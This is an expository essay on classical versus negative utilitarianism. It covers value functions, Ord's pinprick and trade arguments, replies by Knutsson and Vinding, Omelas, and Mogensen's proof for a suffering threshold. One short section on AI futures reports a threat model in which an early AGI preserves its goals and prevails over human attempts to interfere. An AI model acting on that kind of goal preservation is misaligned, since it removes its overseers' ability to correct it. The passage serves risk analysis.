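# Negative and Classical Utilitarianism and the Value of AI Futures

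## How the two theories score happiness and suffering

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome, with equal concern for everyone. Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness minus total suffering, weighted equally. Negative utilitarianism is a family of views on which reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, or is all that matters.

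The two theories mostly agree in everyday choices. For example, both favor curing a painful disease, because this reduces suffering and usually makes people happier. They disagree about outcomes that contain a lot of happiness and some suffering. Moral philosophers have argued about such outcomes since the 1950s. People who write about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) now consider them too, because advanced AI could lead to futures with far more happiness, or far more suffering, than the world has had so far.

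### Popper's remark and Smart's name for it

Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) traces negative utilitarianism mainly to a few remarks in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper objected to the slogan "maximise pleasure" because it puts pleasure and pain on one continuous scale, with pain as a negative amount of pleasure. He wrote that, morally, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and especially not one person's pain by another person's pleasure. In his view, someone who is suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. He wanted to replace the greatest happiness of the greatest number with a more modest demand, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

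Popper's reasons were largely political. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* ties them to his distrust of utopian planning. He thought that rulers who set out to make people happy tend to impose their own scale of values, and that they excuse present misery as necessary for the happiness of a later generation. He also thought that citizens agree more easily on what counts as misery than on what would make them happy.

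R. N. Smart named the proposal in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) and objected that it would oblige a ruler to end all human life if he could do so painlessly. (The encyclopedia entry mistakenly credits Popper with the name.) Smart conceded that his example did not quite fit Popper, who had paired this principle with two others, toleration of the tolerant and no tyranny.

According to Ord, Popper replied that the conclusion would presumably follow if "minimise suffering" were a criterion of right action, but that he had never meant it as one. He had offered three rules of thumb for public policy, not for individuals. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed in a 1989 paper, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in R. N. Smart's sense. So Popper did not hold the theory that his remark founded. But the remark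 goes further than a rule for governments needs to. Whether pleasure can outweigh pain is a question about the value of outcomes, and one can answer it either way whatever one thinks of the state.

### Five value functions

A value function is a rule that ranks outcomes from better to worse, often by giving each a number. Here, an outcome is everything that happens after a choice. H is the total happiness in an outcome and S is the total suffering, both zero or more and summed over every being that can feel. Fricke defines suffering as any mental state that the being in it would rather not experience (*Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, "Different versions of negative utilitarianism", 2002). Ord uses "happiness" to stand for whatever makes a life go well. The formulas work on either reading.

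Classical utilitarianism values an outcome as its happiness minus its suffering, or H − S. Happiness outweighs suffering when it makes an outcome good on balance despite the suffering in it. On the classical view, a large enough H outweighs any amount of suffering.

Ord distinguishes four grades of negative utilitarianism by how much priority they give to suffering over happiness. In absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so the value is −S. In weak negative utilitarianism, enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, but a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, with k above 1, so the value is H − kS. In the simplest case k is constant, but Ord also allows the happiness needed to outweigh suffering to rise more than proportionally as suffering increases.

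Lexical negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Outcome X is better than outcome Y if X has less suffering, or if the two have equal suffering and X has more happiness. This rule ranks outcomes without giving them scores. If happiness and suffering can take any value on a continuous scale, no numerical score can match this ranking. Each level of suffering would need its own interval of numbers to fit the different levels of happiness, and the number line does not have room for that many separate intervals.

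Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism holds that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, while happiness can outweigh lesser suffering. It divides S into T, the suffering beyond the threshold, and R, the rest. X is better than Y if it has less T, or if the two are equal in T and X has the higher H − R. A proponent could also weight R by some k. The threshold may apply to the intensity of suffering, so that torture lies beyond it and toothache does not, or to the total amount.

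Other authors divide the family differently, mainly in which views they call "weak". Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in an essay on future generations and energy use, distinguished sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism. They divided these broadly into strong views, which give all weight to negative wellbeing, and weak views, which give positive wellbeing some weight but less. Knutsson (2019) draws the same distinction. By that division the lexical view is weak, because happiness breaks ties, although in practice it is nearly as severe as the absolute view. Ord uses "weak" only for the view with an exchange rate, H − kS, and this narrower sense is more useful for comparing formulas.

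### Three outcomes compared

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rules and are not estimates. Outcome A is a large, flourishing population with some real misery, where happiness (H) is 100 and suffering (S) is 10. Outcome B has no one who can feel anything, so H and S are both 0. Outcome C is a small, contented population with H = 20 and S = 1.

| Value function | A (100, 10) | B (0, 0) | C (20, 1) | Best to worst |
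|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: H − S | 90 | 0 | 19 | A, C, B |
| Weak, k = 15: H − 15S | −50 | 0 | 5 | C, B, A |
| Absolute: −S | −10 | 0 | −1 | B, C, A |
| Lexical: S, then H | S = 10 | S = 0 | S = 1 | B, C, A |

The absolute and lexical views agree here because no two outcomes have the same amount of suffering. They would disagree if we added an outcome D with H = 50 and S = 0. A lexical negative utilitarian prefers D to the empty world B, while an absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent between them.

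The weak ranking depends heavily on k. When k is below about 8.9, the order is A, C, B, the same as the classical one. Between 8.9 and 10 it is C, A, B. Between 10 and 20 it is C, B, A, and above 20 it is B, C, A, which is also the absolute and lexical order. Knowing that someone is a weak negative utilitarian therefore tells us very little unless we also know her k. Even a very high k does not make the weak view the same as the lexical one. At k = 1,000, an outcome with one unit of suffering and 1,001 units of happiness is still better than the empty world on the weak view, but on the lexical view no amount of happiness could make it better.

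The table doesn't show whether any of the suffering lies beyond the threshold, so it can't settle the ranking on the lexical threshold view. If none of the suffering in A or C does, the order is the classical A, C, B. If two of A's ten units of suffering are torture and C's one unit is mild, A drops to last place and the order is C, B, A. This matches the weak negative utilitarian ranking at k = 15, but if the happiness in A were multiplied by a million, the weak view would rank A first while the threshold view would still rank it last.

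### What a unit is, and who bears it

All this arithmetic assumes that units of happiness and suffering are comparable. Ord raises this as a problem for H − kS in particular. There is no natural common unit, and he can think of only two ways to define one. The first is to measure both by how morally good or bad they are, but then a unit of each matters equally by definition, so k is 1 and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. The second is to measure both by how much they add to or take from a person's own wellbeing. This gives k a meaning, but it lets the view count a trade as bad even when it benefits the only person affected. Suppose someone gladly accepts 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, as people do when they train for a race. She is better off by 5, but with k = 15 the trade scores 10 − 75 = −65, so it is bad overall.

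Fricke reaches a similar verdict. He argues that we can put happiness and suffering on one scale only by asking which combinations people would choose, and he sees no reason to then distort their answers by a fixed factor k. He considers it counterintuitive but intelligible to claim that people are wrong and happiness never makes up for suffering, but he finds it very odd to claim that they are wrong by a factor of exactly k. If he is right, the moderate version of negative utilitarianism has a weaker foundation than the extreme ones, even though its rankings are easier to accept.

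Totals also don't show who suffers. Fricke gives an example with two people and three possible worlds. In the first world, person 1 has 2 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and person 2 has 3 and 1. In the second, person 1 has 4 and 6, while person 2 stays at 3 and 1. In the third, person 1 has 2 and 6, and person 2 has 6 and 1. Subtracting suffering from happiness gives classical totals of −1, 0 and 1, so a classical utilitarian prefers the third world. The suffering totals are 6, 7 and 7, so an absolute negative utilitarian prefers the first.

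Fricke then tries a rule that none of the five formulas captures. He subtracts each person's suffering from that person's happiness and counts only the lives that come out below zero. Person 2 is always above zero and so isn't counted. Person 1 comes to −3, −2 and −4 in the three worlds, so the second world ranks best. The rule keeps half of Popper's remark, since a person's happiness can make up for their own suffering but not for anyone else's.

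### Ranking, duty and belief about what works

People who argue about negative utilitarianism often conflate a ranking of outcomes, a theory of right action, and an empirical belief about how to do the most good.

The formulas above only rank worlds. The absolute formula ranks the empty world B above A, but it doesn't imply that anyone should turn A into B. That duty requires adding consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Ord takes every form of negative utilitarianism to combine such a ranking with consequentialism, but a person can accept the ranking without the duty. Knutsson and Vinding point out in their *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024) that someone may believe that nothing is good in itself and also that it is wrong to destroy anything.

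People who rank outcomes the same way can still disagree about duties. Fricke observes that someone who gives suffering absolute priority may regard promoting happiness, once suffering is as low as it can be, as a further duty, as praiseworthy but optional, or as morally neutral. Ord objects to the optional version, arguing that a consequentialist who recognises no duty to increase happiness can have no complaint against destroying it either. Meeting this objection requires a separate rule against destroying happiness, and adopting such a rule means departing from consequentialism.

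The empirical belief is that relieving suffering is usually the most effective way to do good. Suppose a donor can relieve 50 units of suffering or add 5 units of happiness to lives that already go well (invented numbers again). Relieving the suffering raises H − S by 50 and adding the happiness raises it by 5, so a classical utilitarian chooses the relief without giving suffering any extra weight. Ord thinks almost all classical utilitarians would accept this belief, and that it explains the appeal of negative utilitarianism better than the theory itself does. The two theories can disagree when the donor could add more happiness than the suffering they could relieve. If the choice is between relieving 1 unit of suffering and adding 5 of happiness, the classical utilitarian adds the happiness. A weak negative utilitarian with k = 15 counts the relief as 15 and chooses it. Absolute and lexical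 negative utilitarians also choose the relief.

Ord offers a further test for anyone persuaded by Popper's remark. Popper compared a person who suffers with a person who is doing well, and those two differ in how well off they are as well as in what they need. Ord therefore asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give a little happiness to someone whose life is wretched. A reader who prefers to help the wretched person may care about the worst off more than about suffering as such. One view of that kind is prioritarianism, which is a different theory from negative utilitarianism.

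### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is the wider category, covering any moral view, utilitarian or not, that gives special priority to reducing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding treat membership as a matter of degree and include many views that no utilitarian would accept. Some of these views combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Others centre on character and on virtues such as compassion, and they find a similar priority in some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics. Their clearest example is a principle Ohlsson proposed in 1979, which forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation, however large the total benefit. The category also includes Popper, among those who make suffering the main concern of politics and leave private conduct freer.

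One can also arrive at a focus on suffering without giving it extra weight. Some people hold the Asymmetry, the claim that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Knutsson and Vinding find it plausible that no experience has positive value for its own sake, so that a life can be no better than flawless, though their wider case does not depend on this. If no experience has positive value, H is zero in every outcome, and the classical formula H − S ranks outcomes exactly as −S does. The dispute is then about whether happiness has any positive value, rather than how much weight it should get.

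Suffering-focused views vary widely, so an objection to one may not apply to another. R. N. Smart's argument about a painless end to human life applies only to views that rank outcomes by something close to −S and require us to bring about the highest-ranked one. Someone who believes in rights, or who sets k at 2 and thinks most lives are happy, can accept the argument and still hold a suffering-focused view.

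### Terms for futures with AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to shape the long-term future according to its goals. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers intend it to pursue. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works on preventing suffering in the long-term future. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains why an early AGI's goals could persist. A system that judges every plan by its present goals has reason to ensure that its later versions keep them. If it also prevails over its rivals and human attempts to interfere, those goals could stay in force for a very long time. One worry is a near miss, an AGI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that makes the outcome very bad.

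An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The guide sorts s-risks by whether the suffering is a side effect of a large project, is inflicted on purpose by an agent, or arises without any agent, as the suffering of wild animals does now. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent an s-risk. An aligned system can carry out a project that its makers intend and that involves enormous suffering, and a misaligned system can have goals that involve none.

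Because these are risks, the formulas are usually applied by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome with no happiness and a million units of suffering lowers the classical total by 1,000 and the weak total by 15,000 at k = 15.

The largest values of H and S in this literature come from digital minds, which are minds run on computers. They can be happy or suffer if they are conscious, and computers could run them in numbers that no biological population on Earth could match. Whether any of them would be conscious is unsettled. The guide claims only that they might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, and it describes even that claim as philosophically controversial. The answer affects every formula above, because a universe with trillions of digital minds that feel nothing, and no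 one else in it, has H = 0 and S = 0, the same score as the empty outcome B.

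## A happy world with one pinprick

Ord tests the absolute and lexical views on an imaginary world full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering. Its people already exist, so the case doesn't depend on whether it is good to create new happy beings. A threat then arises that would destroy almost all their happiness, leaving them only mild pleasures. Ord, borrowing from the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes these as listening to muzak and eating potatoes. One person can decide whether this happens.

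In a second version, one inhabitant pricks her thumb on a rose thorn. The pain is tiny, and she finds the pleasure of smelling the rose already outweighs it. But the only way to spare her the prick is to reduce everyone's life to muzak and potatoes.

To compare the verdicts, we can assign invented values of 1,000,000 units of happiness to the utopia, 1,000 to the muzak world and 1 unit of suffering to the pinprick.

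| Value function | Loss of happiness, no pinprick | Loss of happiness that spares one pinprick |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Prevent the loss | Prevent the loss |
| Weak | Prevent the loss | Prevent the loss unless k is above 999,000 |
| Lexical threshold | Prevent the loss | Prevent the loss, if a pinprick is below the threshold |
| Lexical | Prevent the loss, because happiness breaks the tie | Bring about the loss |
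| Absolute | Indifferent | Bring about the loss |

Ord thinks that the first version will move almost anyone who holds the absolute view to the lexical view, and that the pinprick will then move them to a threshold view. He separately objects to the threshold view on grounds of continuity, because it must put a sudden jump somewhere on a smooth scale of pain. Neither version counts against the weak view at any value of k that anyone is likely to defend.

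### Whether the people in the utopia lose anything

Ord calls the loss catastrophically worse for everyone in the utopia, including the woman who is spared the pinprick. Magnus Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022). He thinks words like "threat" and "reduced" lead readers to imagine disappointed people, although nobody in the muzak world is supposed to be bothered. If people there were bothered, they would be suffering, and an absolute negative utilitarian would oppose the loss.

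Vinding also suspects status quo bias, the tendency to favor whatever we start with. To remove it, he starts from an empty world and asks whether to create blissful beings or perfectly untroubled ones. In that case, he doesn't find it clear that choosing the untroubled beings would be a mistake. He also reverses the case, so that people who live in undisturbed contentment, and prefer it, would have it "destroyed" by intense bliss and a small pain that none of them asked for.

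Ord's people exist whatever happens, though, and he objects that they end up worse off. Vinding's version starts from an empty world, so nobody exists yet to be made worse off. Many people who see nothing wrong with not creating bliss would still object to taking it away from someone. The reversed case keeps the people fixed but gives them a preference against the change, and that preference may explain much of our reaction to the case.

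Gustafsson (2022) gives a cleaner test in *Against negative utilitarianism*. The same people live equally long in both outcomes, and neither outcome is the starting point. In one, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture contains as much suffering as a billion pinpricks (an invented figure), the blissful outcome contains more suffering once there are more than a billion people. Absolute negative utilitarians must then choose the torture, and so must lexical ones, because they let happiness decide only when the amounts of suffering are equal.

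In *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding argues that the case is repugnant because pinpricks are added up until they outweigh torture, and that classical utilitarians add them up too. If we replace the bliss with a century of neutral experience, a classical utilitarian also chooses the torture. Someone who thinks torture is worse than any number of pinpricks rejects the torture in both cases.

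He also offers a mirror-image case against classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone lives a neutral century and then feels one tiny pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. With enough people, a classical utilitarian must choose the outcome with the torture. Gustafsson replies that if the pleasures match the pains, most people would be better off in that outcome, or at least not much worse off. Vinding objects that this reply assumes the classical view and ignores the person who is tortured.

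The mirror image is a problem for classical utilitarianism, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson's original case against the absolute and lexical views. Both views still require taking a century of bliss from almost everyone, and torturing someone, to prevent pinpricks. The threshold view avoids this if torture lies beyond the threshold and pinpricks don't. The weak view avoids it too, unless k is so high that a pinprick outweighs a century of bliss.

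Defenders of the absolute view can reply more directly by denying that bliss is better for anyone than untroubled calm. Vinding points out that Epicureans and many Buddhists have denied this. If they are right, nobody in the muzak world is worse off, and Ord's objection fails. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the people of the utopia would lose nothing of value to them, and most people will find it easier to believe that the absolute view is false. Another option is to hold that we should minimise frustrated preferences. People who want to keep their happiness then have a strong claim against losing it, although it would still have been better not to create them with preferences that go unmet.

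In a further reply about the pinprick, Vinding treats the moment of pain as a victim in its own right and doubts that pleasure at other moments can make up for it. This applies Popper's rule about one man's pain and another man's pleasure to different moments of a single life. The woman with the rose disagrees because she thinks the smell was worth the prick. It is hard to see why the pain of one moment should outweigh her judgement of her whole life.

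### Five units of suffering for ten of happiness

Ord considers his worse-for-everyone argument the main one because he thinks it applies to every form of negative utilitarianism. People often accept discomfort for something they enjoy, as when they go to the gym, sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time, or stay for the end of a film while hungry. Ord then supposes that everyone wants to make the earlier trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, which would make each of them better off.

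On the weak view, each trade has a value of 10 − 5k. This is positive if k is below 2, zero if k is 2 and negative if k is above 2. So someone with k = 1.5 approves of the trade (+2.5), and someone with k = 3 rejects it (−5).

Choosing a lower k doesn't solve the problem because, as Ord notes, it is easy to construct a new example. Suppose a person accepts s units of suffering for h units of happiness. She benefits if h is more than s, but the weak view counts the trade as bad if h is less than ks. For any k above 1, some values of h lie between s and ks. With k = 1.5, accepting 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness makes her better off by 1, but the weak view scores the trade as 6 − 7.5 = −1.5. If a million people make this trade, they all gain, but the weak view counts the outcome as worse by 1.5 million.

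Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians must reject all such trades, however large the gain. Threshold negative utilitarians can accept them when the suffering is below the threshold, if they give happiness and milder suffering equal weight. Ord accepts this but finds the sudden change in weights at the threshold odd.

Knutsson (2016), in a reply to Ord, starts with the everyday examples. A healthy person at the gym may not be suffering, and even if we count the strain as suffering, exercise prevents worse suffering later, such as poor sleep and ill health. The hungry filmgoer who leaves early may be frustrated at not knowing how the film ended. Vinding adds that good food relieves cravings and that music and books relieve stress and understimulation. On this account, happiness often matters because it relieves or prevents suffering, so even an absolute negative utilitarian has good reasons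 to have friends and go to the theatre.

This is a good reply to the examples, and it helps explain why the absolute view looks stranger in thought experiments than it would in practice. But it doesn't answer the argument, because Ord can stipulate that the happiness prevents no suffering. Knutsson does look for a case like that. He imagines someone who lets a medical company make her ill for pay, and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is reasonable to call this imprudent. A classical utilitarian would probably agree, since a slightly better drink isn't worth a bout of illness. To test the views, we need a case where the happiness matters more to the person than the suffering does, and in that case Ord's conclusion is much harder to reject.

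Knutsson also describes two positions that avoid the argument. The first is that suffering counts for more than happiness in a person's own wellbeing, as well as morally. Suppose we measure both in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes someone can detect, and each step of suffering lowers her wellbeing three times as much as a step of happiness raises it. Accepting 5 steps of suffering for 10 steps of happiness would then leave her worse off by the equivalent of 5 steps of happiness, so the view that rejects the trade is consistent with her interests. The second position is that nothing is good or bad for individuals, and we can only judge which mental states there should be more or less of. If so, no outcome can be worse for everyone.

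Whether Ord's argument works therefore depends on where a weak negative view adds the extra weight to suffering. In *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, Knutsson (2016) separates two steps, the first from happiness and suffering to a person's wellbeing, and the second from wellbeing to the value of the world. Ord's argument works against a weak view that adds the weight in the second step, but not against one that has already added it in the first.

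The second kind of weak view has a difficulty too, because the people Ord describes want the trade. If it makes them worse off, they are wrong about their own lives, and a defender of the view needs to explain why. Vinding replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem with people who refuse to accept 5 units of intense suffering in exchange for 10 units of intense pleasure. That is true if something other than people's own choices determines the size of the units. If their choices determine it, the classical view never implies that people are wrong about their own lives, but a weak view with k above 1 sometimes does.

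Bruno Contestabile suggests a different response in his review of Ord's essay, *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian* (2016). He would let people weigh happiness against suffering within their own lives, and give suffering extra weight only when comparing different people. Gustafsson defines a similar theory, weak lifetime negative utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally within each life, then multiplies any negative lifetime total by a constant above 1. Suppose a person whose life stands at −20 makes the 5-for-10 trade. Her life rises to −15, and with a constant of 3 its contribution rises from −60 to −45. Anything that improves a life also improves the overall total, so the worse-for-everyone argument doesn't apply. The theory also favours keeping the utopia, because a blissful life with one pinprick is still far above zero. Contestabile concludes that Ord's objections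 refute the absolute, lexical and weak views but not this one. He is right about trades within a life, the only trades Ord's argument covers.

Prioritarianism, which Ord finds more plausible than negative utilitarianism, can run into the same objection. Knutsson cites Torbjörn Tännsjö's 2015 example of a patient whose remaining life would contain 100 more units of happiness than of suffering. If a prioritarian gives suffering enough extra weight to turn this +100 into −1, her view implies that she shouldn't save the patient, even though the patient's life is worth living.

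### The scale underneath k

Ord's charge that the weak view is incoherent depends on the lack of a natural common unit for happiness and suffering. He graphs the view as a line that is steeper on the suffering side, and finds only two candidates for the horizontal axis. Using moral value makes k equal to 1, and using wellbeing leads to the 5-for-10 trade.

Knutsson and Vinding both answer that classical utilitarians need the same axis. If happiness and suffering have unrelated units, it is meaningless to call the line steeper on one side or equally steep on both. So the charge is no reason to prefer the classical view to the weak one. It also doesn't apply to the absolute view, which doesn't require measuring happiness, or to the lexical view, which allows no trade-offs between the two.

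Knutsson thinks the lexical threshold view may not need a common scale either. Someone can point to an instance of torture and claim that no happiness makes up for it, without saying how many units of happiness it equals. He compares this to claiming that some suffering is worse than any amount of heat is good, which doesn't require measuring suffering in degrees. But a threshold view that also weighs milder suffering against happiness needs a common scale for those comparisons.

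Several people have proposed what the axis could measure. Vinding suggests felt intensity, so that a weak negative utilitarian can claim that suffering of a given intensity is worse than happiness of the same intensity is good. Jamie Mayerfeld, a philosopher who defends such a view, believes we can roughly match the intensities of happiness and suffering by intuition. West (2022), in *[TikTok] Comparability between suffering and happiness* proposes a physical unit. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the most suffering that a brain built from the same particles could produce.

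Derek Shiller objected in a comment that there may be too many possible units, perhaps a hundred thousand, each implying a different exchange rate. West agreed this was a good point. West's proposal still shows that the weak view can be coherent, because k has a meaning once we choose a unit, but the size of k depends on that choice. Someone with k = 3 for felt intensity might have k = 1 for particles, and so would count as a classical utilitarian by West's measure. Ord's charge is too strong, but a weak negative utilitarian has to say which unit she uses and why it is the one that matters.

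Knutsson doubts that we can measure happiness against suffering without making value judgements. He imagines two people comparing the despair of someone about to commit suicide with the joy of a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked for all her life. One considers the two equal in size. The other thinks that matching the despair would take a heroin rush, or more happiness than any human has ever felt. Both could apply the formula H − S to the same world and get different totals. One might count 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, for a total of 90. The other might count 100 and 150, for a total of −50, which is what the weak view gives at k = 15 on the original numbers. If Knutsson is right, it may be arbitrary whether we say they disagree about the weight of suffering or about its amount.

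### What "net positive" presupposes

A future is net positive in the classical sense if H − S is above zero. Knutsson (2016) explains that calling a future net positive requires measuring everyone's happiness and suffering on a single scale, on which we can add amounts and compare their ratios, as we do with weight. Suppose Ann's suffering is −2 and Ben, Chloe and Diana each have a happiness of 1. The total is +1. If we halve the size of the unit, Ann's number becomes −4 and the others become 2 each, so the total is +2, which is still positive. But if nothing fixes the unit of happiness relative to the unit of suffering, we could also give Ben, Chloe and Diana 0.5 each and leave Ann at −2. The total is then −0.5, although nobody feels any different.

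The total also depends on where the scale's zero point is. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, gives two conditions for treating answers on a happiness scale as real quantities. The steps must be equal, so that going from 6 to 7 is as big a change as going from 2 to 3, and one person's 7 must mean the same as another's. Even if both conditions hold, we can't tell from the answers where suffering ends and happiness begins. If three people answer 6 and one answers 2, their total is +4 with the zero at 4, and −4 with the zero at 6.

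If the same people exist in two outcomes, a classical utilitarian can rank the outcomes without knowing where zero is, because moving zero changes both totals equally, but a weak negative utilitarian can't, because the weight k applies only below zero. To claim that a future is net positive, though, a classical utilitarian needs a zero point too.

According to Knutsson, most economists reject measurement of this strength, while philosophers are somewhat more optimistic. He thinks that claims about the balance of happiness and suffering in the far future are partly value judgements. He also quotes Parfit, who held that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose having both over having neither. For example, a sublime view from a summit might make it worth enduring intense cold. Parfit thought such comparisons were very imprecise but often true.

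On Parfit's account, two people could agree about every experience in a future, make no counting errors, and still disagree about whether it is net positive. Anyone who calls a future net positive should therefore state the exchange rate they used between suffering and happiness, and ideally the range of rates over which the claim holds. A future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering stays positive until suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, while one with 100 and 90 turns negative once the weight on suffering, k, passes about 1.11. On the absolute view, neither future is positive, because the best possible score is zero.

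## One tortured life beside any number of happy ones

A lexical threshold negative utilitarian lets happiness outweigh a pinprick, so the rose thorn isn't a problem for her view. She disagrees with classical utilitarians when some of the suffering is extreme. Suppose we could add any number of blissful lives to the world, but only if we also added one life of extreme torture that plays no part in producing the bliss.

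Suppose, for illustration, that each blissful life contains 1,000 units of happiness and the tortured life contains 1,000,000 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian accepts the package if it includes more than 1,000 blissful lives. A weak negative utilitarian with k = 15 accepts it if it includes more than 15,000. A threshold negative utilitarian who places this torture beyond the threshold rejects it however many blissful lives it includes. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians also reject it, and would do so even if the only suffering were a pinprick.

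Many people are inclined to say "never" when they imagine suffering the torture themselves. Even *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, which attacks the threshold view, begins by granting that hardly anyone would willingly accept extreme suffering, whatever the reward. Ord doubts that such reactions tell us much when the numbers are large. He discusses David Pearce, who wrote that no amount of happiness can justify the horrors of Auschwitz, and whom Ord takes to hold the threshold view. Ord tries to weigh the suffering of the about 1.1 million people who died there against one year in the lives of seven billion people, and finds that he has no strong intuition. A million and a billion feel much the same to us, but the comparison depends on the difference between them.

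### The child in Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city that would lose all its prosperity and delight if anyone relieved the misery of one child kept in a cellar. Most citizens come to accept this, but some leave and never return. William James described a similar case in 1891, and Jamie Mayerfeld uses it to support the idea that no amount of bliss can make up for such suffering.

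Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, explains our reaction differently. He thinks we sympathise with the people who leave because the city is wronging the child. Their leaving doesn't help her, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to make the world better. Someone can believe that it is always wrong to use an innocent person in this way and still think that the city's happiness outweighs the child's misery.

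Mayerfeld claimed in 1996 that his intuition stays the same when the suffering is no longer a means to anyone's happiness. Mogensen finds that his intuition does change. He imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the happiness of Omelas does not depend on her misery, except that rescuing her would destroy it. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

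This variation also has a problem, because the rescuer would have to ruin the lives of a whole city, and many people object to that whatever they think about the value of outcomes. A cleaner test would compare two worlds without asking anyone to turn one into the other. One world contains Omelas and the distant child, and the other contains neither. People who agree about Le Guin's story may well disagree about which world is better, so the story supports the threshold view much less than it first appears to.

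### Five premises that lead to "never"

Mogensen also gives an argument for the threshold view that doesn't depend on reactions to torture in a story. His version of the view is about whole lives. Some lives are so bad that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many good lives we add with it and however good they are. He derives this from five premises:

1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
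2. Transitivity: the relation "at least as good as" carries over, so if it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z.
3. Separability: adding the same people to two populations doesn't change how the two compare.
4. The denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
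5. Bad lives can always outweigh good ones: whatever good lives we add to the world, the result is worse overall if we also add enough bad lives, even if each of them is only slightly bad.

The fourth premise is named after Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In Tim Mulgan's version of the reverse, some vast population of people whose lives are almost worth living is worse than ten billion people living long lives of pure agony. Many philosophers find this as hard to believe as Parfit's original.

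Suppose, as the fourth premise allows, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than every number of slightly bad lives. The proof first shows that the same must then be true of one tortured life. If one tortured life were not worse than every number of slightly bad lives, then by completeness it would be at least as good as some particular number of them, say 1,000. By separability, we can add one tortured life to both sides, so two tortured lives are at least as good as 1,000 slightly bad lives and one tortured life. We can also add 1,000 slightly bad lives to both sides of the original comparison, so 1,000 slightly bad lives and one tortured life are at least as good as 2,000 slightly bad lives. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 slightly bad lives.

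If we keep going, ten billion tortured lives turn out to be at least as good as ten trillion slightly bad ones. This contradicts the fourth premise, and we would reach the same contradiction with any number in place of 1,000. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

The rest of the proof brings in the happy lives. Let X be the world as it is and Y any population of good lives. By the fifth premise, there is some number n of slightly bad lives for which X is better than X + Y + n slightly bad lives. We have just shown that n slightly bad lives are better than one tortured life, so by separability X + Y + n slightly bad lives is better than X + Y + one tortured life. Writing ≻ for "is better than", we get:

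X ≻ X + Y + n slightly bad lives ≻ X + Y + one tortured life

By transitivity, X is better than X + Y + one tortured life. The proof doesn't limit the size of Y or how good its lives are, so no amount of bliss in Y can compensate for adding the tortured life.

### The price of rejecting a premise

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He wants to find out what we must give up to avoid it, partly because the threshold view seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable.

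He can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability nearly as hard to deny. Without separability, whether it is good to add people to the world can depend on people far away or long dead. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, has this result. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to our decision whether to have children.

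Completeness is easier to give up, since some populations are plausibly neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. But only the first half of the proof uses it, and the other premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of bliss can outweigh. If that number is ten billion, it is only one in 10^18 of the 10^28 expected future people in an estimate Mogensen cites. So a future in which almost everyone flourishes could still be worse than no future. Mogensen also shows that, even without completeness, adding one tortured life along with any number of good ones is never at least as good as adding nobody.

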